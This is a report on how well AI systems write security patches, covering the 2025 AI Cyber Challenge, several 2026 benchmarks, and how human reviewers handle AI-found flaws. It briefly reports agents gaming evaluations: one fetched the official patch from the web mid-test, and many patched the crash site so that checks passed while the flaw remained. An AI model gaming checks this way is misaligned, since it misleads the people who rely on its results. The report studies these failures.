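| Team | Score | Accurate patches | Patch accuracy | Spending |
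|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | 31 of 37 | 83.8% | $103,300 |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | 19 of 24 | 79.2% | $39,600 |
| Theori | 210.7 | 20 of 63 | 31.7% | $31,800 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | 14 of 60 | 23.3% | $75,400 |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | 11 of 11 | 100% | $57,800 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | 3 of 4 | 75.0% | $39,800 |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | 1 of 3 | 33.3% | $7,800 |

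Much of Team Atlanta's winning margin came from its system working to the end of the competition. The organisers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system showed no activity after the third phase, and Theori's showed none after the fourth. Lacrosse's system produced more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw, then ran out of resources and crashed. A bug in 42-b3yond-6ug's software stopped most of its patches from reaching the organisers. Team Atlanta's system had failures too, including on every challenge from Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files.

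In the 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge, a machine that stopped working could still win because its services kept earning points, but in the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge it would have earned nothing more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

These breakdowns provide little evidence for or against human approval, since an approver reviews patches and doesn't restart crashed servers. They matter more to a company that wants to leave such a system unattended. The company could let the software patch without approval and still keep an engineer on call to notice when it stops.

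Trail of Bits finished ahead of Theori for second place because its submissions were more accurate. Before penalties, Theori had about 227 points and Trail of Bits about 220, but Theori lost 16.3 points for inaccurate submissions while Trail of Bits lost 0.6.

Theori's 31.7% may understate the share of its patches that fixed a flaw. When several patches fixed the same flaw, the organisers selected the smallest set that covered all the flaws and counted the rest as inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues found that Theori and Fuzzing Brain had submitted bursts of invalid patches on one or two challenges, probably because they generated many in parallel without removing enough duplicates.

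The teams' designs support this explanation but also suggest another. The four teams with accuracy of 75% or more all calculated the smallest set of patches needed before submitting, while the three teams below 35% did not. But those three were also the only teams to submit patches for flaws they hadn't proved, so the figures don't show how much of their low accuracy came from duplicates and how much from guessing.

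Shellphish's record of 11 correct patches out of 11 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a system that was right 90% of the time would match it nearly a third of the time. Zhang and colleagues attribute the result partly to strict filtering and partly to which flaws the system happened to patch.

The percentages probably overstate how well the systems did. A patch that stopped the attack but failed the project's functional tests earned no points but did not count against accuracy, on the grounds that the project's own automatic checks would catch the problem. Patches counted as accurate if they passed the organisers' checks, yet when Zhang and colleagues reviewed patches from two simpler agents by hand, they found many that had passed such checks and were still wrong.

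The systems also made mistakes at the first approval point, where they decided whether to accept a reported flaw. The organisers sent out 13 reports, eight genuine and five false. 42-b3yond-6ug's system judged ten correctly and Shellphish's nine. Team Atlanta's accepted one only if it could match the report to a proven flaw, but it wrongly matched two of the false reports. Trail of Bits's system used a similar rule and answered only one report, correctly.

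Language models extended what the machines could find. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues separately ran ordinary fuzzing, which found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The finalists proved 22 that it missed, including some that required a valid PDF or spreadsheet file, which random changes to an input rarely produce. Infinite loops remained hard to repair, because a program that hangs gives little information about where the fault is. Several teams found flaws in Apache POI, but none successfully patched any of the seven planted there.

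### Two sets of totals

*AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense*, DARPA's announcement of 8 August 2025, reports that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43. No system found the other nine, and 11 were found but not patched. The announcement at one point describes the 43 as 68% of the flaws identified, but they are 68% of all 63 and 80% of the 54 found.

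DARPA counts a flaw as patched if any of the seven teams' systems patched it, so a company that installed only one system should expect it to patch fewer flaws. The teams made 99 accurate patches in total, more than the 43 planted flaws they repaired, because several teams often patched the same flaw and some also patched real flaws.

In the semifinal, the systems had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. Some of the improvement in the final probably came from a rule change. The semifinal accepted a patch only if the system had found the flaw itself, while the final tested each patch against all teams' proofs. The finalists also had more freedom to set up their own computers.

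The two accounts differ most on real flaws, meaning those the organisers had not planted. DARPA reported 18, six in C programs and 12 in Java programs, and said the systems patched 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues list 25, ten in C and 15 in Java, of which the systems patched 12. Neither account explains the difference. DARPA published its figure on the day it announced the winners, so later analysis may have added some flaws or separated crashes that DARPA had counted as one. By either count, the systems found real flaws in widely used software and offered patches for between about half and three-fifths of them.

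Many of these flaws were less serious than the term "zero-day" might suggest. Most of the Java flaws made the program run out of memory or exceed a limit on nested operations. An attacker could use such a flaw to crash a service, but probably not to take it over.

The average cost also depends on what is counted. DARPA reported an average of about $152 per "competition task" and said that systems took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch. The teams spent about $355,000 in all, or roughly $960 for each team's attempt at each of the 53 challenges, so DARPA must have been counting smaller tasks. The total comes to about $3,600 for each of the 99 accurate patches, including the cost of finding the flaws. A skilled developer might write one patch for less, but could hardly search 24 projects in six days.

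### After the contest

DARPA promised to release all seven systems as open-source software, and four teams published theirs on the day of the result. DARPA and ARPA-H offered another $1.4 million in prizes to teams that built the technology into software used by critical infrastructure.

By February 2026 the finalists' systems were public, but Zhang and colleagues still saw obstacles to using them. The systems ran on cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, while a volunteer developer may have one machine and almost no money. Projects would also need to pay for language models and decide how to fit machine-written patches into their normal review. A Georgia Tech project called OSS-CRS had begun to give the systems a common framework to make them easier to run and combine.

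The finalists also relied on harnesses and build tools that people had prepared for every scored challenge. Zhang and colleagues list automating this preparation as work for future contests. They also suggest letting systems attack each other's patches, a test that the 2025 rules did not include.

Neither contest put a machine's patch on a system that people depended on. In 2016 the machines installed their patches on running services, but the only users were rival machines and the organisers' test scripts. If a service broke, its owner lost points. In 2025 the systems sent their patches to a scoring server, which took the place of the people who accept findings and code changes, so nobody had to decide whether to release or install the patches.

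People took over the handling of the real flaws once the systems had submitted their work. Kudu Dynamics and two partner organisations coordinated reports of the flaws to the projects' maintainers, who still had to decide how to respond. In one case, the maintainers had found and patched the flaw themselves at about the same time.

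## Do AI-written patches fix the flaw?

A company that let AI install patches without approval would depend on automatic checks much like those in the AI Cyber Challenge. Tests in 2026 suggest that such checks are too weak. The best AI systems stopped the known crash for about 90% or more of the flaws, but stricter tests and human reviewers rejected between a fifth and two-fifths of the patches that had passed the easier checks.

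### Plausible patches and correct patches

A patch is plausible if it passes every available automatic check, and correct if it removes the flaw without changing the program's intended behaviour. Many plausible patches are incorrect because of patch overfitting, which means they pass the tests used to check them but leave the flaw in place or break other behaviour. One example is the web server patch that rejects only a length of minus one.

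Patches that pass the tests without fixing the fault are an older problem than language models. GenProg, an early repair program, tried many small changes to a faulty program and kept those that passed its tests. By 2015 it was clear that most of these patches were wrong. GenProg had correctly repaired only 2 of 105 faults, and two similar programs had repaired 2 of 24 and 3 of 105. Some of the tests did not check whether the program's output was correct, and many of the patches amounted to deleting a feature.

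Language models write much better patches, but they can overfit in the same way if the main test is whether the crash stops.

### A fault in the compiler, a crash in the virtual machine

A patch can stop a crash without removing its cause. One example involves a flaw in mruby, a compact version of the Ruby programming language. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the developers' repair of this flaw with an AI agent's.

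In mruby, a compiler translates source code into simple instructions, and a virtual machine carries them out. When a function call has 14 or fewer arguments (the values the function works on), the compiler puts each in its own slot. With 15 or more, it packs them into an array (a list stored as a unit) and puts the array in a single slot. The virtual machine reads the slots according to the number of arguments.

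In one case the two stages disagree:

1. A program makes a call with 13 ordinary arguments, one argument passed by name and one value to assign, which makes 15.
2. The compiler should start packing at 13 ordinary arguments, but one line of its code uses 14 as the limit. It leaves the arguments in separate slots.
3. The virtual machine counts 15 arguments and expects the first slot to hold an array.
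4. It finds something else, such as a number, treats it as the location of an array and reads memory it should not touch. The sanitizer reports a crash in the virtual machine.

The developers corrected the limit in the compiler. The agent instead added a check in the virtual machine, at the point of the crash, that the first slot holds an array. This stops the reported crash, but the compiler still arranges the arguments wrongly.

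| Call with 15 arguments | With the agent's patch | With the developers' patch |
|---|---|---|
| Changes part of a string; the first argument is a number | The new check prevents the crash | The virtual machine finds the array it expects |
| Changes part of an array | A different routine, which has no check, still reads the wrong memory | The virtual machine finds the array it expects |
| Changes part of a string; the first argument happens to be an array | The check passes, and the virtual machine mistakes that array for the whole list of arguments | The virtual machine finds the array it expects |

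The last call may be the most troublesome, because it gives a wrong result without crashing and the sanitizer has nothing to report.

Agents often patch the place where the program crashed. Shen and colleagues tested Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with the GPT-5.6 Sol model on an older set of 300 flaws. In 81% of its patches, Codex changed a function listed in the crash report, which shows the functions that were running when the program crashed. Developers had repaired 92 of the flaws outside the listed functions, but in 64% of those cases Codex changed a listed function and still stopped the crash.

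### How many plausible patches are wrong

To measure the problem, Shen and colleagues built 213 repair tasks from 32 projects written in C and C++. They deliberately chose flaws whose cause lay outside the functions in the crash report. Each agent received the code, the input that caused the crash and the sanitizer's report, with a budget of $5 per task for most agents. A patch solved the task only if it met three conditions:

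- It stopped the original crash and every variant the researchers could generate.
- The program gave the same results on ordinary inputs as a correctly repaired version.
- The program passed the project's own tests.

Across 11 agents, the patches stopped the original crash in 83.1% of tasks but solved only 45.3%. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the crash in 97.2% and solved 59.2%. There were 67 tasks that no agent solved. Raising Codex's budget to $25 increased its solve rate only to 61.5%, so money was not the main obstacle.

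The top three systems from the AI Cyber Challenge did worse than general coding agents running on the same newer models. Team Atlanta's system solved 48.4% of the tasks, even with four times the budget. Its designers had built parts of it around weaker models, and the fixed procedures that helped those models seem to have hindered the newer ones.

When developers fix a flaw, they often add tests of how the repaired code should behave. For a second evaluation of AI-written patches, Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, collected such tests for 112 past bugs in 84 projects written in C, C++, Go and Rust.

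In one example, PHP's range() function, which makes a list of values between two limits, crashed if the first limit was 9.9 and the second an empty list. One possible patch rejects any call in which either limit isn't text. This stops the crash and passes all PHP's older tests, but it also rejects a call with the number 9.9 and the text "0", which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' new test catches this mistake.

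Patches from Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model in that study, stopped the crash for 90.2% of the bugs but passed the developers' tests for only 60.7%. They passed the projects' older tests 94.6% of the time, so those tests did little to separate good repairs from bad.

Human review found a similar gap. After the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues gave the competition's 63 planted flaws to two simpler agents, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had two people examine every patch that passed the automatic checks. They judged 20 of one agent's 53 patches wrong and 26 of the other's 57. The review took two person-weeks, or about 45 minutes per patch.

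Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with models available in February 2026. The best combinations of agent and model correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, and about 20% of their plausible patches were wrong.

| Agent or model | Flaws | Passed the easier checks | Correct by the stricter test | Share of passing patches that failed it |
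|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple repair agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 57 | 31 | 46% |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 53 | 33 | 38% |
| Best combinations in February 2026 | 63 | About 56 | About 45 | About 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 112 | 101 | 68 | 33% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 | 207 | 126 | 39% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the flaws and the checks differ, but newer models do better on the same flaws. The share of wrong patches fell from 38% to about 20% on the 63 competition flaws, and from 44% with Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 33% with Claude Opus 4.7 on the 112 bugs.

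In *CWE-bench*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026) gave even newer models a harder job. They created 250 tasks by planting flaws of 185 types in real open-source programs. The agents were told what the program did and what threats it faced, but they had to find the flaws themselves before fixing them. A patch passed if it blocked the researchers' exploits and kept the program working.

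Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 67.1% of attempts, Muse Wonder in 66.1%, Gemini 4 Argon in 65.0% and GPT-6 Astra in 64.2%. The failures include attempts in which the agent never found the flaw or the model's safety filter blocked the request, so the results don't measure how often a plausible patch was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but a company would still need a reliable way to tell which attempt had worked.

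### What the wrong patches do

Zhang and colleagues sort the wrong patches into five kinds:

- **Wrong cause.** The patch hides the symptom. For example, several agents dealt with an infinite loop by setting a maximum number of repetitions.
- **Incomplete repair.** The patch blocks one route to the flaw and leaves another open.
- **Changed behaviour.** One patch stopped a crash in an image library but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures.
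- **New bug.** One patch removed an instruction that released memory, so the program gradually used up more of it.
- **Missing specialist knowledge.** In Wireshark, agents trusted the length that a network packet gave for itself, although an attacker can put any number there.

Team Atlanta examined 145 wrong patches from its own test. The most common problem, found in 55 of them, was that the patch changed how the software behaved. Thirty-eight patches treated the symptom, and 28 added a check that was too weak. Some patches had more than one problem.

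An incomplete patch may leave the owner about as exposed as before, though people may also stop looking for the flaw because they think it is fixed. A patch that changes how the software behaves can instead stop a service that was working.

The difference can decide whether review is worth the wait. In the earlier calculation, which used invented values, waiting 12 hours for approval cost about $213,000, and review saved $60,000 because 5% of actions were wrong. If 20% of plausible patches are wrong and each costs $2 million, review saves $240,000, so waiting is better. But if only the patches that change behaviour cost that much, and they make up the same share as in Team Atlanta's sample, then about 8% of plausible patches cost $2 million each. Review then saves about $91,000, so acting at once is better. A company therefore needs to know what its AI's wrong patches do as well as how many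 there are.

### The dispute over 1Password's study

Mierczuk and colleagues at the password-manager company 1Password found the lowest success rate. They chose six flaws disclosed between March and May 2026 whose official fixes involved several files, functions or routes through the code. One was Copy Fail, a Linux kernel flaw that lets an ordinary user take control of the machine.

ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote 6,480 patches for these flaws. The researchers excluded 400 because the model appeared to have looked up the official repair. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the results for the rest:

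| Result | Share of patches |
|---|---|
| Removed the flaw and did no other harm | 26.0% |
| Removed the flaw but wrongly changed the program's behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

More than a third of the patches that removed the flaw were fragile. Spring AI, a toolkit for building AI applications, for example, passed users' text to a component that could run commands hidden in that text. Both models often tried to neutralise dangerous characters in the text, but the proper repair was to replace the component with a restricted one. According to 1Password, 17% of all patches robustly repaired the flaw.

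The study is a poor measure of how well AI can patch under good conditions. The researchers deliberately gave some agents wrong information, to imitate a mistaken report from a colleague or a tool. The share of clean repairs rose to 31% when agents had only correct information, and fell to 15% when they had a wrong account of the cause or the repair. Trail of Bits, in a reply that Wheeler cites in the Open Source Security Foundation's guide, found that some instructions also prohibited testing and that the models ran on their default reasoning settings. By its count, 86% of 3,067 patches blocked the exploit the researchers supplied. That doesn't contradict the 26%, since a patch can block one exploit and still be wrong.

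The grading is a more serious weakness, because the two models graded their own and each other's patches. Flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026), a hostile review that quotes the paper's later pages, reports that the grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time. For Copy Fail, 248 of 783 patches repeated a mistake from the kernel developers' first fix, and the graders flagged it in only 24. The study may therefore have counted some bad patches as clean, although its misleading instructions also made good patches less likely.

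The paper also examines two patches from Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that uses AI to find and repair flaws in open-source software. Mierczuk and colleagues present them as a case where their testing tool would have revealed the limits of AI patching. People supervised the work on these patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says that the company's experts direct the work, check the findings and prepare repairs with each project's maintainers.

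Trail of Bits was therefore defending its own work when it replied to 1Password. Hussain (2026) says in *FLAWED’s Flaws and What This Means for Industry Research* that everyone who wrote the 1Password paper had come to the company from Trail of Bits. Hussain, who also used to work at Trail of Bits, found arithmetic errors in the paper and disputes its claim that little earlier research existed.

### Why the error rates could mislead

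Researchers often choose difficult flaws, so their results understate how well AI handles routine repairs. Shen and colleagues left out flaws that an agent could locate from the crash report, and 1Password left out simple repairs. The 63 competition flaws cover a wider range of difficulty, which may be one reason the best systems did better on them.

A correct patch can also fail a test. In one of Le and colleagues' trials, an agent properly repaired Fiber, a toolkit for building websites, and added a test. The developers' test changed the same lines of the same file, so the evaluation software couldn't install it and recorded a failure. Such clashes affected up to 32% of cases in one run, and the researchers now restore the test files before grading. Developers' tests may also be too narrow to pass a good repair that uses a different design. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote checks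 of their own that had relied on the patch resembling their model answer.

Other errors make AI look better than it is, because agents can copy a repair that someone has already published. Le and colleagues saw Claude Code fetch the official patch from the web within its first few steps, and in another trial it found a nearly identical repair in the project's history. Even without the web, a model may reproduce a patch from its training data. On the older set of 300 flaws, Shen and colleagues found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely matched the developers' own. For their new tasks, they moved each flaw into a later version of the program and rewrote the surrounding code, and close matches almost disappeared.

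Copying is no help with a zero-day, and for an n-day the owner can simply install the official patch.

The instructions given to the AI also affect its score. When Le and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each program, the share of C and C++ bugs for which it stopped the crash rose from 72% to 92%, but its success rate on the developers' tests rose only from 28% to 36%. In *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, Pogorelec (2026) advises buyers to ask vendors what information the AI had, whether it had internet access and whether the score includes the maintainers' tests.

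Human patches fail as well. The kernel developers' first repair of Copy Fail contained a mistake that they corrected in the next change. The maintainers of freenginx, a web server in Patch the Planet, replaced one of Trail of Bits' patches with their own, and flyingpenguin reports that the new version let a visitor crash the server. Two examples are too few to estimate a failure rate. None of these tests compared AI and human repairs of the same flaws under the same conditions, so they show that AI patches often need correction, but not that a developer's first attempt would be better.

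A patch at the crash site is sometimes deliberate. *Fixing 7,400 Bugs for 1$* (Zheng, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes such patches as a cheap way to make exploitation harder when the root cause is difficult to find. They can be a reasonable stopgap if the vulnerability report stays open.

### Checks that catch more wrong patches

The easiest improvement is to test each patch against several proofs of vulnerability. Shen and colleagues generated new ones by altering the original input so that the program followed almost the same path before diverging. In ten minutes, this produced a median of 33 new crashing inputs per flaw, compared with four from ordinary fuzzing. When patches were tested against the new inputs, the average pass rate fell from 83% to about 66%. A variant that changes part of an array would show that the agent's mruby patch is inadequate, but crashing inputs would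 not reveal the call that gives a wrong result without crashing.

Fuzzing the program again after the patch can find routes to the flaw that the patch left open and crashes that it introduced. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the higher-scoring teams in the AI Cyber Challenge, accurate patching was associated with using several proofs, fuzzing after the patch or having a model review its own work. But fuzzing mostly detects crashes, and relatively few wrong patches cause new ones. In Shen and colleagues' tests, 95.7% of patches caused no new memory error on ordinary inputs, while only 75.5% kept the program's output correct.

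Comparing outputs on ordinary inputs catches many of the remaining mistakes. Without this check, Shen and colleagues would have counted another 8.1% of tasks as solved, on average. They examined all 18 of Codex's patches that failed only this check, and every one was wrong. AutoPatchBench, a set of tests that Meta (2025) released for flaws found by fuzzing, instead compares the internal state of individual functions. Shen and colleagues warn that this can reject a good patch, because two programs can produce the same output by different steps.

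A larger difficulty is that the comparison needs a correctly repaired program, which a company facing a new flaw doesn't have. It could compare the patched program with the old one instead, but in the mruby case this would favour the wrong patch. The old program mishandles the call whose first argument is an array. The developers' repair changes that result, so the comparison would flag the repair, while the agent's patch leaves the wrong result in place and would pass. The developers' tests that Le and colleagues used also didn't exist until somebody had written the official repair, so the strictest checks in these studies aren't available to an autonomous system patching a new flaw.

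A second AI model can judge a patch without a known correct version for comparison. Team Atlanta had GPT-5.3 Codex choose among plausible patches from several agents. Its choices nearly always beat the best single agent on the flaws where at least one patch was wrong, and three candidates were usually enough. Seeing a clean repair beside a clumsy one probably makes the choice easier, but this method can't produce a correct patch if every candidate is wrong.

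Asking a model whether one patch is correct appears to be less reliable. The graders in 1Password's study missed about 90% of the repeated kernel mistakes. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues cite research in which AI judges agreed with each other but disagreed with the results of running the code. In their own work, the researchers used panels of AI judges to find weaknesses in their tests, reviewed the disagreements by hand, and based the score on the tests alone.

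Even the combined checks let some bad patches through. Shen and colleagues reviewed accepted patches by hand and found that 7.1% of Codex's left part of the root cause in place. Counting these as failures would reduce Codex's success rate from 59% to about 55%. The fuzzer had never produced an input that reached the remaining problem. The researchers suggest symbolic execution, which treats inputs as unknown quantities and works out which values would lead the program down each path.

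Formal proof goes further by showing mathematically that a program meets a stated requirement for every possible input. Its weakness is that somebody has to write the requirement. The agent's patch would fail a requirement that mruby never read the wrong memory, because changing part of an array still causes such a read. But if the agent added its check to every routine that reads arguments, the program might meet that requirement and still mistake one array for the whole list. To exclude that error, the requirement would also have to specify how mruby should pass arguments, so its writer would need to understand the rule that the compiler broke.

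## Who approves AI-written patches today, and what review catches

Automatic checks let many wrong patches through, so the large repair programmes still rely on people. The developers who maintain each project decide whether to accept a patch, and most programmes also have engineers check the work before sending it. This review catches many false or exaggerated reports, but there is much less evidence on how many bad patches it stops. Thousands of reported flaws remain open.

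### What the programmes automate

CodeMender is an AI agent from Google DeepMind that repairs vulnerabilities. In the six months before its launch in October 2025, it contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, according to TechRadar's *DeepMind's latest AI tool wants to detect and repair software vulnerabilities*. SecurityBrief UK reported that human researchers reviewed every patch before Google submitted it.

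In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service for fuzzing open-source software. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, explain how the two work together. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory error in a C or C++ program, CodeMender looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The system then checks that the patched program compiles, no longer crashes and still passes its functional tests. Finally, a Google engineer reads the patch before it goes out with the vulnerability report.

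Projects already enrolled in OSS-Fuzz receive these patches unless they opt out, and Google sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code. Kilian and Ingram call the engineers' review "a temporary measure" for the beta phase. If Google drops that review, the project's own maintainers will be the first people to read each patch.

OpenAI's Patch the Planet involves more people. In one of its methods, AI identifies the pattern behind a publicly known flaw and searches other programs for the same mistake. More AI agents then filter out likely false positives and duplicates. Supervising engineers from Trail of Bits reproduce the remaining findings and reassess their severity. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers reviewed every finding before a maintainer saw it, because the models produce many false positives. Maintainers decide which patches to deploy.

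In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos models, and also runs its own scans of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the open-source results. Six outside security firms reproduce the flaws the models find, judge how serious they are and write reports for the maintainers.

But many reports now reach maintainers without the firms' check. Of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported by 2 November 2026, 3,225 went directly to maintainers. For most of the reports, then, maintainers alone now decide whether to accept the finding, which is the first approval point.

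GitHub also leaves the decision to developers. Its Dependabot tool warns them when their software depends on a component with a known flaw. Vibe Coding Weekly reports that Dependabot can now pass a warning to Copilot, Claude or Codex, which opens a draft pull request. This is a proposed change that waits for a developer's decision.

| Programme | Flaws | Patches written | Patches accepted | Who approves |
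|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeMender, first six months | Not published | Not published | 72 | Google's researchers, then maintainers |
| Patch the Planet, running total | 2,055 | 679 | 472 | Trail of Bits' engineers, then maintainers |
| Glasswing, open-source software, to 2 November 2026 | 37,966 candidates, 5,087 reported | Not published | 629 flaws patched, whoever wrote the fix | Outside firms for some reports, then maintainers |
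| Dependabot with AI agents | Not published | Not published | Not published | The project's developers |

None of these programmes merges or installs AI-written patches without review. Xint, which sells AI repair tools, argues that no enterprise could want an AI to deploy changes to production unsupervised. There is no published record of unreviewed patches on real systems, so nobody can compare their failure rate with that of reviewed patches.

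### How many patches maintainers accept

Patch the Planet has the most detailed figures. Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives a running total for 72 codebases, whose projects had merged 472 of the 679 patches written (70%). The other 207 were still open.

The share of patches merged is not quite an acceptance rate. All 679 patches are either merged or open, so either no project had refused one or the total omits refusals. Some of the 207 open patches may also be waiting only because nobody has read them yet.

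In the programme's first week, projects merged 37 of 64 pull requests, but Trail of Bits explained that these included new tests, security scanning and features that maintainers had long wanted. A developer might readily accept an extra test but hesitate over a change to how the program handles passwords.

People write the fixes for some flaws that AI finds. Trail of Bits privately reported eight problems in aiohttp, a toolkit for building web services in Python, and the maintainers wrote and merged all eight fixes within hours. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, wrongly cites this as an example of AI-generated patches reaching production quickly. PHP's maintainers likewise led the repair of the critical flaw that researchers found with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026.

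Hyrax reports that human reviewers have marked as fixed more than 70,000 findings from Codex Security, OpenAI's code-scanning tool. This figure shows that people act on the tool's findings, but it doesn't measure how many of the tool's own patches they accepted.

### What reviewers catch

The clearest evidence on review concerns flaw reports rather than patches. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a check of 1,752 findings in open-source software, all of which Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical in severity. Outside firms did most of the checking.

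| Reviewers' verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real, and high or critical in severity | 1,094 | 62% |
| Real, but less serious | 493 | 28% |
| Not a valid vulnerability | 165 | 9% |

Reviewers corrected more than a third of the model's judgements, usually because it had overstated how serious a real flaw was. A team with time for only one repair in a given week may fix the overstated flaw and leave a more dangerous one open.

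By November the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings of all severities and confirmed 94.2% as valid. Anthropic counts a finding as valid even if somebody had already reported the flaw or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it, for example because an attacker could not normally reach the faulty code. The percentage is therefore the share of reviewed findings that were real bugs, and the share that a project considers worth fixing can be much lower.

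Anthropic's OSS Scanner sends AI-written reports, without human review, to projects that have asked for them. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers assessed 97 serious findings from an early version. They judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but duplicates, and one invalid.

The curl team's experience was much worse. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the team had assessed 25 of the scanner's 34 published reports. It decided that 19 of the 25, about three-quarters, were not vulnerabilities and accepted the other six as low in severity.

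The two results may not conflict. Curl's developers have had their code scanned many times, so fewer serious flaws may remain. They also know which inputs an attacker can control and which dangers the documentation already covers, and an outside tester may not. One maintainer in Patch the Planet similarly complained that other AI-generated reports were usually right that a bug existed but "almost always wrong about the security model of our project".

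Projects can write down some of this knowledge. Trail of Bits found that models without guidance rate everything as critical. It also found that the security documentation of pyca, a group of Python cryptography projects, sharply reduced false positives, and that simple AI tools are good at spotting duplicate reports.

### Reviewers who can test, and reviewers who can only agree

A reviewer with a working exploit can test both the reported flaw and the AI's patch by running the exploit on the old program, applying the patch and running it again. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that a report with a real exploit attached is "basically job done for an engineer", who can verify it at once.

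That shows whether the flaw is real, but not whether the patch is complete. To check the web server's patch, the reviewer would also have to try lengths other than minus one. An administrator who receives the finished update without its source code could test whether the server still works, but would probably miss an incomplete patch. An office manager with only an "approve" button couldn't even run that test, and is the kind of reviewer the rubber-stamp argument is about.

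The researchers who checked AI-written patches after the AI Cyber Challenge needed about 45 minutes to review each one properly. Xint says its tools often cut the human work to less than 30 minutes per fix, including checks after the patch, but it has a commercial interest in that claim. Even at 30 minutes each, a developer who did nothing else could review only 16 patches in an eight-hour day.

Tired or hurried reviewers can be too trusting or too dismissive. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, is a particular danger when the machine is usually right. Someone who has approved 30 good patches in a row may barely read the next. Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that follows many false alarms. A developer who has just rejected 19 false reports may dismiss a twentieth that is real.

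Acceptance rates don't show how often reviewers accept wrong patches or reject good ones. Suppose 20 of 100 patches are wrong. A 70% acceptance rate could mean that reviewers rejected all 20 wrong patches and 10 good ones, or that they rejected 30 good patches and accepted all 20 wrong ones.

The earlier comparison of waiting with acting at once depends on this share, written there as *c*. The repair programmes publish no figure for it. They could measure it by mixing unlabelled patches with known faults into the reviewers' normal work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Repeating this with and without a working exploit would show how much being able to test a patch affects the share they catch.

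### Found but not fixed

Human review can't keep up with what the models find. When Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) appeared in October, the company had more than 29,000 candidate flaws and had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November the dashboard listed 37,966 candidates, of which the outside firms had reviewed only 6,376. If none of those 6,376 were among the flaws that Anthropic reported directly, about 28,000 candidates had been neither reviewed by the outside firms nor reported to a maintainer.

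The next queue is at the projects. Openwall (2026) reproduced the dashboard's figures for 22 May, which show how it has grown:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate, they would need nearly four years to clear the existing queue even if no new reports arrived.

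The true number of open flaws could be lower, because some of the 4,458 are false positives, duplicates or problems that a project has decided not to fix, and Anthropic may miss fixes that projects do not announce. It could also be higher, since Anthropic says that it and its partners have confirmed many more flaws that they have not had the capacity to report.

Outsiders have questioned the data. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote in June that almost nothing had been patched and that there was "something fishy" about figures the company would not explain in detail. In November VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes. Just 15 had been added in two months, while findings rose by almost 12,000.

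VulnCheck's figure is probably too low. It comes from labels in Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings, but the dashboard showed 629 patches on the same date. VulnCheck also found 442 entries crediting Anthropic in CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the critique with the dashboard and concluded that the critique is only partly right. Cornelißen also notes that the dashboard omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products. Even with 629 patches, about seven in eight reported flaws had no known patch.

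A shortage of people explains much of this. OpenAI cites research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard showing that, in 94% of the widely used open-source projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote more than 90% of the code added in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly so they had time to design patches.

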